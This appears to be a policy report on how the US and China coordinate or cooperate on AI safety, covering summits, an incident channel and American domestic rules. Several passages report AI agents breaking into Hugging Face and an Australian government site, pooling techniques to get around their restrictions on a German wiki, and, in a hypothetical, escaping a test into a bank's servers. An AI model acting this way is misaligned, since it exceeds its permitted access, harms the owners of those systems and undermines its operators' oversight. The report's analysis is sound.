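# Coordination and cooperation on AI safety between governments that distrust each other

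## What is the difference between coordination and cooperation on AI safety?

Rival governments can try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two different ways. Suppose the United States and China each order their AI companies to test new models, the trained systems behind chatbots and similar products, before releasing them. Each government does this because an unsafe model made in its own country could hurt people there, so it would continue even if the other stopped. Now suppose instead that each government holds back a powerful new model only as long as the other does the same. If one releases its model, the other loses its reason to wait, so each has to keep track of what the other is doing.

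The matching test orders are coordination, or parallel action, because each government takes its own safety measures for its own reasons. The two may inform each other or time their announcements together, but neither's measures depend on the other's. The mutual restraint is cooperation. The governments pursue a goal both accept, and each changes its behavior because the other does too.

### The dangers, and how they cross borders

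The argument is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. People worry mainly about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct. The United States and China both acknowledged these worries in 2023, when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*).

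Both have become more concrete since then. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. Both attackers and defenders can use such an ability. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the announcement the turning point for efforts to restart talks between the two countries. In July about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, another American company, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

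*U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents turned a defunct German wiki about software into a message board and posted there roughly 18,000 times, pooling techniques for getting around their restrictions. Neither episode was a catastrophe, and neither amounts to loss of control in the full sense, which would mean that nobody could stop the agents. But in this one, an American company's agents ended up on a German website over the ordinary internet.

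A cyberattack travels the same way, and a pathogen designed with AI help would travel with its hosts. Many models are also easy to move. Chinese companies publish almost all of theirs for anyone to download, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that users can then modify them without the developer's knowledge or control. So a government that regulated its own companies perfectly would still face whatever developers in other countries release.

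That applies to every country, but the United States and China matter most because they build the most powerful models. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute most global AI progress to the two. An agreement that excluded either country would leave a large part of the problem unaddressed.

### Two tests

To classify a real arrangement, it helps to ask whether either side's action depends on the other's and whether both sides accept the same goal. In cooperation, the answer to both questions is yes.

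The dependence test works best when it asks whether a government would keep its measure if the other government dropped its own. In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If that is right, the statement was coordination, even though it looked like a deal. But their argument relies on an interpretation of both governments' motives, which outsiders can seldom check until one side changes course.

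The tests can give different results. Two governments may both want to keep AI-designed weapons away from terrorists while each polices only its own companies. They share a goal, but neither's actions depend on the other's. Or China might offer stricter safety rules in return for looser US export controls on advanced AI chips. Each side's action would then depend on the other's, but the trade would fail the goal test because China's goal would be to get the chips.

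Two governments may not need to share much of a goal. They can disagree over censorship, surveillance or who should lead in AI and still both want to keep control of their own systems. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), an essay by a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries need "agreement on catastrophe" and that broad shared principles can wait. But even a narrow goal must mean the same thing to both governments. They do not share the goal of "safety" if one means keeping models under their operators' control and the other means keeping chatbots off forbidden political subjects.

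### From separate action to joint work

Between ignoring each other and working side by side, governments have several intermediate options.

| Step | What the governments do | An example with AI | What depends on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate action | Each acts without regard to the other | Each writes its own testing rules and tells nobody abroad | Nothing |
| Parallel action | Each moves in the same direction for its own reasons | Both order tests of new models and announce it at the same summit | At most the timing |
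| Parallel action with mutual information | Each also tells the other what it is doing and what has gone wrong | An incident channel, an agreed line for quick warnings of serious AI incidents | The flow of information |
| Reciprocal commitments | Each makes a promise that holds only as long as the other keeps its own | Neither releases a model above an agreed level of danger | The restraint itself |
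| Verified agreement | Each also lets the other check | Inspectors confirm that a paused project has stopped | The restraint and the access |
| Joint work | The two pool people or equipment for one task | A mixed team tests models from both countries | The whole task |

The line between coordination and cooperation falls between exchanging information and making reciprocal commitments, but it is not completely sharp. A government that sends warnings only as long as it receives them is already reciprocating in a small way, though its safety measures at home stay independent. Information can also change behaviour without any promise. If Washington learned that Beijing was testing its models carefully, and felt less need to hurry as a result, American policy would have come to depend on Chinese policy.

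The rows are in order of how much each side's action depends on the other's, not how hard each step is. Joint work comes last because neither side's part makes sense alone, yet some of it could be fairly easy. *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) recommends joint research, incident reporting and red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and argues that none of this needs shared laws. Two laboratories that ran such a test together would lose little if the partnership collapsed, while a country that stopped training its best models could lose a great deal if its rival did not stop too.

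### How other writers use the words

People who write about AI know this distinction but have no settled names for it. The nearest match is "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan (2026) uses in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* for a policy in which each country reduces risk "regardless of what the other does". MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the phrase and say it excludes one side testing its models, or restraining development, only because the other agrees to do so too. Such parallel action is coordination by the definition above, but the title of their article uses the word "cooperate". China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reverses the terms, treating research "cooperation" as the groundwork and policy "coordination" as a harder step that might come later. Using "coordination" only for parallel action is therefore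 a convention, and other conventions appear in the literature.

Most later definitions of cooperation in political science descend from Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), which defines it as governments adjusting their behaviour to one another's actual or expected preferences. Keohane contrasts cooperation with "harmony", in which each government pursues its own interest without regard for the others and automatically helps them in doing so. Harmony requires no communication and, in Keohane's view, is rare. Even friendly countries that all stand to gain from trade quarrel, because governments protect the industries that lose out and push the cost abroad. In "discord", governments see each other's policies as obstacles and make no attempt to adjust. Cooperation is a response to actual or potential conflict, so governments have no need of it where there is none.

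When parallel action on AI safety works, it closely resembles harmony, because each government protects itself and makes the other safer as a result. Confusingly, Keohane uses "policy coordination" to mean the process of adjustment that leads to cooperation. His definition of cooperation is also less strict than the goal test, since each government only has to find that the other's policies help it towards its own objectives, whatever those are. Under his definition, the governments do not even have to negotiate.

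Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguishes two kinds of problem. In the first, the parties mainly want to avoid a particular outcome, such as a collision. They then need coordination, and a convention is enough. For example, a driver who runs a red light risks an immediate crash, so the rule is self-enforcing. In the second, each party does better by cheating while the rest comply, as a cartel member does by selling more than its share. Stein calls the remedy "collaboration", and it requires ways to monitor for cheating and secure compliance. Reciprocal commitments and verified agreements on AI would mostly be collaboration in this sense, because a government would gain by secretly continuing development while its rival paused.

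Stein's coordination, however, differs from parallel action, since drivers at a crossing care very much what the other drivers do. The term can cause the same confusion in game theory, where a "coordination game" has at least two acceptable outcomes and the players want their choices to fit together, as when drivers settle which side of the road to use. Each player's best move depends entirely on the other's, which is not true of parallel action.

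A more recent paper, Graefrath and Jahn's *Conceptualizing Interstate Cooperation*, distinguishes three kinds. Cooperation is "minimal" when states adjust to each other tacitly, "thin" when they do so through open negotiation while each pursues its own goals, and "thick" when they jointly pursue a shared goal. Two states that clean up their factories to modernise their economies, and happen to reduce the pollution reaching each other, are not cooperating, because neither took the other into account. An AI pause that each government wanted purely for its own protection would probably be thin cooperation under this scheme. It would still pass the goal test, which requires only that both governments accept the goal, even if for selfish reasons.

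### Trust and verification

Trust here means how likely one side thinks it is that the other would keep to an arrangement if it expected the same in return. That probability varies with the arrangement. An American official might put it at 80 percent for a Chinese promise to report laboratory accidents and at 20 percent for a promise to halt a military project, so the statement that the two governments don't trust each other is incomplete unless it specifies the arrangement.

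The condition at the end of the definition, "if it expected the same in return", separates two reasons for breaking a deal. A government may have meant to cheat from the start, or it may be willing to comply but fear that the other side is already cheating. As Wagman describes this fear, if Beijing restrained its own developers while believing that American labs were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect. A pause could fail even if both governments were willing to honour it, just because neither believed that the other knew it was willing.

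Verification means checking whether the other side is doing what it said it would, without relying on its word, for example by sending inspectors into a data centre. It concerns what a government does, while trust concerns what it would do, so an inspection that finds no violations in March does not show that the government will comply in May. Verification can still make up for some missing trust if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would settle for making cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly".

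### The claim that cooperation is out of reach

People often argue that the United States and China can manage no more than parallel action, because cooperation requires trust and a shared goal, and they have neither.

Few people state all of it at once, but the parts are easy to find. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to further talks on AI safety. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the substance "will come only after mutual trust is built". MacCarthy and Schonander would put off any talk of red lines or limits on release until the two sides have restored "a minimum level of trust". The analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* treat distrust as the first obstacle to remove. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers some trust necessary even for engagement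 well short of in-depth cooperation. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, notes that the Chinese government has not yet said publicly what it wants from the talks, which makes it hard to tell whether the two governments share a goal.

Many others answer that trust is unnecessary, but they are often talking about a different step. Sun Chenghao, also of the Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that a proposed system for notifying each other of AI incidents does not require the two sides to establish "strategic mutual trust" first, only to admit that they share vulnerabilities. In Hass and Chan, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, Kyle Chan says much the same about practical measures such as nonbinding safety guidelines, as does a commentary in China-US Focus about exchanging information on failures and accidents. Sheehan calls trust "both unrealistic and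 unnecessary" for parallel action. All of them could be right and the familiar argument would still hold, because everything they describe can be done as coordination.

Wagman does contradict it. The essay proposes a pact under which both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development once agreed warning signs appeared, and Wagman thinks this reciprocal restraint is possible without trust. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. But a government can see that a mutual pause would serve it well and still doubt that the other side will pause.

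The argument has two independent parts. Cooperation is out of reach if it requires trust that the two governments lack, or if it requires a shared goal that they lack. Anyone defending cooperation has to answer both parts, perhaps by showing that verification can substitute well enough for trust and that a common fear of catastrophe counts as a shared goal.

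## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

Between November 2023 and early December 2026, the United States and China joined an international declaration on AI risks, backed each other's resolutions at the United Nations, held two known rounds of official talks, and announced several understandings after meetings between their presidents. Almost all of this is coordination. The most they have agreed to in writing is to talk regularly and warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has publicly promised to hold back an AI system if the other does the same.

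### Bletchley, Geneva and the United Nations

The United States and China both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is some evidence that Washington and Beijing share a goal. But they agreed only to identify risks together and to write their own policies, which they expected to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration therefore fails the dependence test, because if one signatory did nothing, the others would have no less reason to act. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the United States and several other governments backed a further statement on testing new models before release, but China did not.

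In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the meeting focused on military uses of AI. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into political and trade disputes. The governments published separate summaries instead of a joint statement, and they did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

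MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that both countries should send senior officials together with technical experts. That would help if the wrong people were the problem. However, Beijing chose its own delegation and may have sent diplomats because it wanted to complain about American restrictions on technology. In that case, the mismatch between the delegations resulted from a disagreement that technical experts would not have resolved.

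The United States and China agreed more easily on two UN resolutions in 2024, partly because the resolutions committed them to less. In March the General Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which excluded military uses. In July it adopted a Chinese draft on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each government co-sponsored the other's text. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and neither one made one country's safety measures depend on another's. Washington may have supported the Chinese draft because Beijing had supported the American one. If so, the two governments traded diplomatic support without changing what either did about its own AI companies.

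### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. It is the most specific thing the two countries have said together about a use of AI, and people who want further agreements often cite it as proof that agreement is possible.

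MacCarthy and Schonander, by contrast, see a parallel declaration, in which each government already favored the policy and they needed to negotiate only the timing and setting. They suggest that any understandings from the current talks could follow the same model.

The American half of this reading is easy to support. The United States committed itself to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and made a similar pledge with Britain and France that year. China gave nothing in return for either, so American policy clearly did not depend on Chinese policy. The Chinese half is less certain, because Beijing had made no such public commitment before Lima. It may have followed the policy privately for years, in which case the summit changed only what it was willing to say publicly. Xi may also have agreed to say it because Biden would say it too, which would make the announcement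 reciprocal even if the policy was not.

But if American intelligence learned that China had automated part of its launch system to respond faster, some American officers would worry that their own missiles might be destroyed before a president could decide whether to launch them. They would press for automation too. So each side's restraint may depend on the other's more than it appears to in calm times.

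Even if MacCarthy and Schonander are right about Lima, the approach used there applies to a limited range of issues. A joint announcement is easy when neither military wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway. The two governments would find it much harder to agree on, say, delaying the release of a profitable AI model, because at least one of them would probably not want to do that on its own.

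### Beijing, New York and Washington

Official talks on AI then lapsed for more than two years. President Trump visited Beijing for a summit from 13 to 15 May 2026. *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, asked whether the summit could move beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. The summit's results on AI were procedural. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors (groups such as terrorists and criminals). On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

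Bessent named a purpose that both governments could plausibly accept, keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, but Guo confirmed only the format, as MacCarthy and Schonander report it. The summit therefore gave the two sides a place to talk but no goal that both had publicly endorsed.

The talks began in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. Before they started, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called them the "first dialogue on AI" within the two countries' regular trade consultations. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan's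 *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

Holding the AI talks inside trade consultations had one advantage over the Geneva talks, because economic officials led both delegations. But it also brought AI into a negotiation about tariffs and investment. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged the governments to keep safety talks separate from export controls and to avoid trading concessions. Officials who discuss AI and trade on the same weekend will find that separation harder to keep, even if they give AI its own session.

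Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On 24 September Trump said super intelligence would be a big topic, but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said this was China's position too. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the remark from a Bloomberg report. Late on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

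The announcement probably wasn't the reversal it looks like, because a dialogue and a warning line leave both countries free to build and release whatever they like. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which is separate from the AI channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

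### September and November in each government's words

The two governments issued no joint text on AI in September or November, so the only way to find out what they agreed is to compare their separate accounts. The September accounts are a White House fact sheet, which Stan quotes, and a short official notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua, titled *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

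Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The official Chinese account has a fuller version in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), and a shorter one in English, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026). The American account comes mainly from two interviews. Trump spoke to NBC that day, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent spoke to CNBC the next day, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

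| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI, which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence", or AI |
| September: purpose of the dialogue | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| September: next session | By November 2026 | In November |
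| September: incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| November: military decisions | Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | No mention |
| November: human control in general | Bessent, before the summit: the two sides expected to exchange best practices for it | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
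| November: limits on AI | Trump: "at least minimum guardrails", with no definition | No mention |
| November: working together | Trump: both leaders have "a strong interest" in SI | Xi: more "communication and coordination"; Trump, in the Chinese-language version only: more cooperation on super intelligence |

The two September accounts differ only in the name they use for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence". Xinhua wrote "AI" throughout its notice. In November, Beijing was willing to translate Trump's preferred term but had still not adopted it. Yang and Wang used the Chinese term for super intelligence only when they paraphrased Trump, and wrote "artificial intelligence" when they reported Xi. The English version omits Trump's sentence.

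This difference in wording may be only a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble later because most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability. An American official could argue that "SI incident" covers only the most powerful models, while a Chinese official could read "AI-related incident" as including incidents with an ordinary chatbot or a self-driving car. The two governments would then disagree about which incidents they had agreed to warn each other about.

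In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Xi described joint work on drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telecom fraud as "cooperation" that had already brought results, but for AI he asked only for "communication and coordination". This difference in wording is weak evidence because diplomats choose such words partly by habit, though it is consistent with what the two countries have done.

### Humans in military decisions

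Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

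Bessent seems to have treated these as the same promise, but they differ in scope. The first covers every military decision that AI makes, which would include a drone choosing where to fly or a defensive gun shooting down an incoming missile. The other two cover only major operations and would not apply to most such systems. "Involved" is also vague. It could describe a commander who reviews the evidence for an hour before approving a strike or one who has ten seconds to press a button.

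The official Chinese account does not confirm any of the three. In its sentence from Xi, he talks about what the two countries *should* do on AI in general and does not mention armed forces. The only agreement Yang and Wang record is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability", the two governments' phrase for their improved relations. That plan might eventually include AI, but Yang and Wang do not say so.

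Bessent may have described the understanding accurately. Official accounts of summits leave a lot out, and Xi's demand for human control over AI would naturally cover weapons. Beijing may also have agreed privately but preferred not to publicize it. But the evidence is weaker than it was for Lima, where both governments published the same commitment. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

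If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is still coordination. He said it had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries, and he described no condition that would release one side if the other cheated. It would be a parallel declaration, as MacCarthy and Schonander describe the nuclear statement, extended from nuclear weapons to other major operations. But in their reading, such a declaration is valuable largely because both leaders make it publicly at the same time, and so far only one side has made this one public.

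### "Minimum guardrails"

Headlines over several days suggested that the leaders had also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from Trump, who, according to BigGo Finance, told NBC that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", and then said of the word "minimum" that "we didn't get into the definition". The article converts its dollar figures into yen, so it may derive from a Japanese report, and the quotations may have been translated.

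The phrase does not appear in either version of the Chinese account. Even taken at face value, Trump's remark describes an opinion the two men shared. No one has said what the guardrails would restrict, who would apply them or when. The same day, Trump also said "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI". His government had tightened restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips to China three days earlier.

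The goal cannot yet pass the goal test because nobody has defined it. But Trump's change of tone allows a softer reading. In September he wanted to leave everything where it was, and by November he was speaking in favor of some guardrails. He is one of the two people who would have to approve any real agreement.

### The missing November session

The governments had set one deadline, which was to hold the next session of the dialogue in November. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)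 noted that China's public summary did not list those subjects. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the session.

By early December, apparently no one had publicly reported that the session took place, and no result had been published. Officials may have met without announcing it. The governments may instead regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had linked the two beforehand. Or the session may have been delayed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be an obvious occasion to announce a new date.

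This is the only promise on AI in the record so far that came with a date, and outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments kept it. A delay of a few weeks would not matter much in itself.

### How the incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two countries have agreed on. Bessent has described it as a direct way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. No one has published a design, but an example can show what the channel would need.

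Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, and the agents escape the test environment and get into a Chinese bank's servers. The company notices and tells a US agency, whose officials decide that the event is serious enough to report. They send Beijing a message explaining what happened, how the bank can recognize the agents' activity, and whether the company has stopped them. Someone in Beijing receives the message, judges whether to believe it, and passes the details to the bank. Without the message, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American computers into a major bank, and might reasonably conclude that the US government was behind it.

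Something similar happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. According to EconoTimes, this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have had more.

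Each step in the example raises a question that the two governments have not answered in public.

The American proposal in New York covered incidents that count as national security threats, but Stan notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each side would give. If the threshold for a warning is low, officials will have to report many minor faults, and each report will tell a rival something about the weaknesses of their systems. If it is high, they will not report near misses, which are often the most useful events to learn from. A warning sent only after damage is done would also come too late for a threat such as an AI-designed pathogen.

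It is also unclear which government should report an incident involving a model that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country modify a Chinese model and use it to attack American hospitals, Beijing may know nothing about the attack. Bessent's description, in which each government reports on "its" models, works best for systems that stay under their developers' control.

Neither government has named an office to staff the AI channel. Bessent's Treasury led the American side of the talks, but a finance ministry would be an odd choice to handle overnight reports of a runaway AI agent. The people on duty would need enough technical knowledge to understand a warning and enough authority to wake someone who can act on it. They would also need to know where their responsibilities end. If an AI agent entered a military network, officials could use either the AI channel or the planned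 line between the two militaries, and two offices might send contradictory messages.

Nothing published so far obliges a government that receives a warning to reply, or the government that sends it to shut down the AI system involved. Neither government has promised to hold off retaliation while it checks the facts. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical accident could therefore still look like an attack.

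A badly defined channel could in some cases make a government more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Once a warning line exists, each government will expect to hear about serious accidents. If Chinese investigators find American AI agents in the bank's servers and no message has come, they may conclude from the silence that the intrusion was deliberate. But the American company might not have noticed it yet, or officials might have judged it too small to report. A clear threshold for reporting would reduce this risk, because both sides would know which accidents should prompt a message.

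A warning could also be false. A government caught spying might use the channel to blame an AI accident for the intrusion. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hold back progress. Routine exchanges would at least let each side compare what the other tells it with what it sees on its own networks before a crisis.

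Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments share information but still act separately, because neither has to change how it builds, tests or releases its models.

The table below puts the whole record in order. The last column gives the highest step that each item reaches on the published evidence.

| Item | Date | What the two sides said or did | Step reached |
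|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Acknowledged possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; each country writes its own policies | Parallel action |
| Geneva talks | 14 May 2024 | Exchanged views; separate summaries and no joint statement | Mutual information, for one meeting |
| Two UN resolutions | March and July 2024 | Co-sponsored each other's texts on trustworthy AI and on AI capacity in developing countries | Parallel action |
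| Lima statement | 16 November 2024 | "Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Parallel action |
| Beijing summit | 13–15 May 2026 | Agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI | A promise of mutual information |
| New York talks | 19–20 September 2026 | Held a first AI dialogue within trade consultations; US proposed incident alerts | Mutual information |
| Washington summit | 23–25 September 2026 | Agreed to a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents | Mutual information, once the channel works |
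| Shenzhen summit | 19 November 2026 | US: humans involved in major military decisions. China: AI should stay "under human control" | Parallel action, if Bessent's account is right |

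## What does each government require of AI developers at home?

The talks left both governments free to decide how to regulate their own companies, so nearly all the protection against dangerous AI still comes from domestic rules. China's rules, which are mandatory and mostly public, focus on what a chatbot tells its users. The main American federal measure focuses on whether a model can break into computers, and it is voluntary on paper and largely secret. The two countries' measures overlap most on cyberattacks. Neither country has many binding requirements for developers on biological weapons or loss of control, and neither restricts powerful models once anyone can download them.

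### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic disclosed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a review in stages. A developer first asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model counts, the developer can let officials examine it for up to 30 days. The model then goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals get a similar tool. The order rules out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

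The order binds officials but not developers, and it deals with only one risk. It doesn't cover biological weapons or an AI system that escapes its operators. It created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where agencies and companies share the software flaws they find and distribute fixes. The Treasury's role may help explain why Bessent, rather than a security official, has led the talks with China.

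The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and does not plan to publish it. The companies invited to the White House agreed to it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know which models the framework covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but officials then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

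Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help people train models to pass it or to hack. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, which already have cleared staff and take no money from the developers. Secrecy also limits how much American safeguards can reassure Chinese officials, who cannot read them.

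The civilian body with the most experience testing models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It helps test models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), but the NSA decides which models count. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and the next one resigned after a few months.

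In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Some critics fear that politics will affect the center's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more influence and money. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform.

### Export controls and the licensing argument

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department took the much blunter step of directing Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with extra protections, three days earlier. Under these protections, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), Fable 5 refused certain queries and automatically passed them to a weaker model.

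American export law can treat letting a foreigner use a technology as exporting it. The directive therefore covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. American citizens could in theory have kept their access, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's citizenship. The models returned on 1 July.

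On 26 June OpenAI offered its next release, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post. On 8 July the administration reportedly cleared the model for a broad launch.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and makes the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that once a company has watched the government force a competitor's best product off the market, it will treat the next "request" as an order. Developers then need permission to release a model, though no law requires it. Conner does not object to government power over releases as such, and grants that the action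 against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress never authorized the system and that a president could use it to reward friends and punish enemies.

The argument is convincing for closed models (those that stay on the developer's own servers) from the largest American companies. But it rests on only two cases, and "licensing" may be too generous a word. A licensing office would normally publish its criteria and let refused applicants appeal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to guess what would satisfy the government.

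The system also has a large gap for open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models but does not restrict open ones after their release. Chinese developers have no reason to join the framework, because it offers them only the American government's goodwill.

### The September accord and state laws

Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, four days after his Washington summit with Xi (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether those controls work, and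 a board committee to read the auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

The accord comes closer to addressing loss of control than the June order does. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protections against unintended system access among the accord's terms, which seems to refer to episodes like the one at Hugging Face. But the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, and the signatories have not promised to publish the audits.

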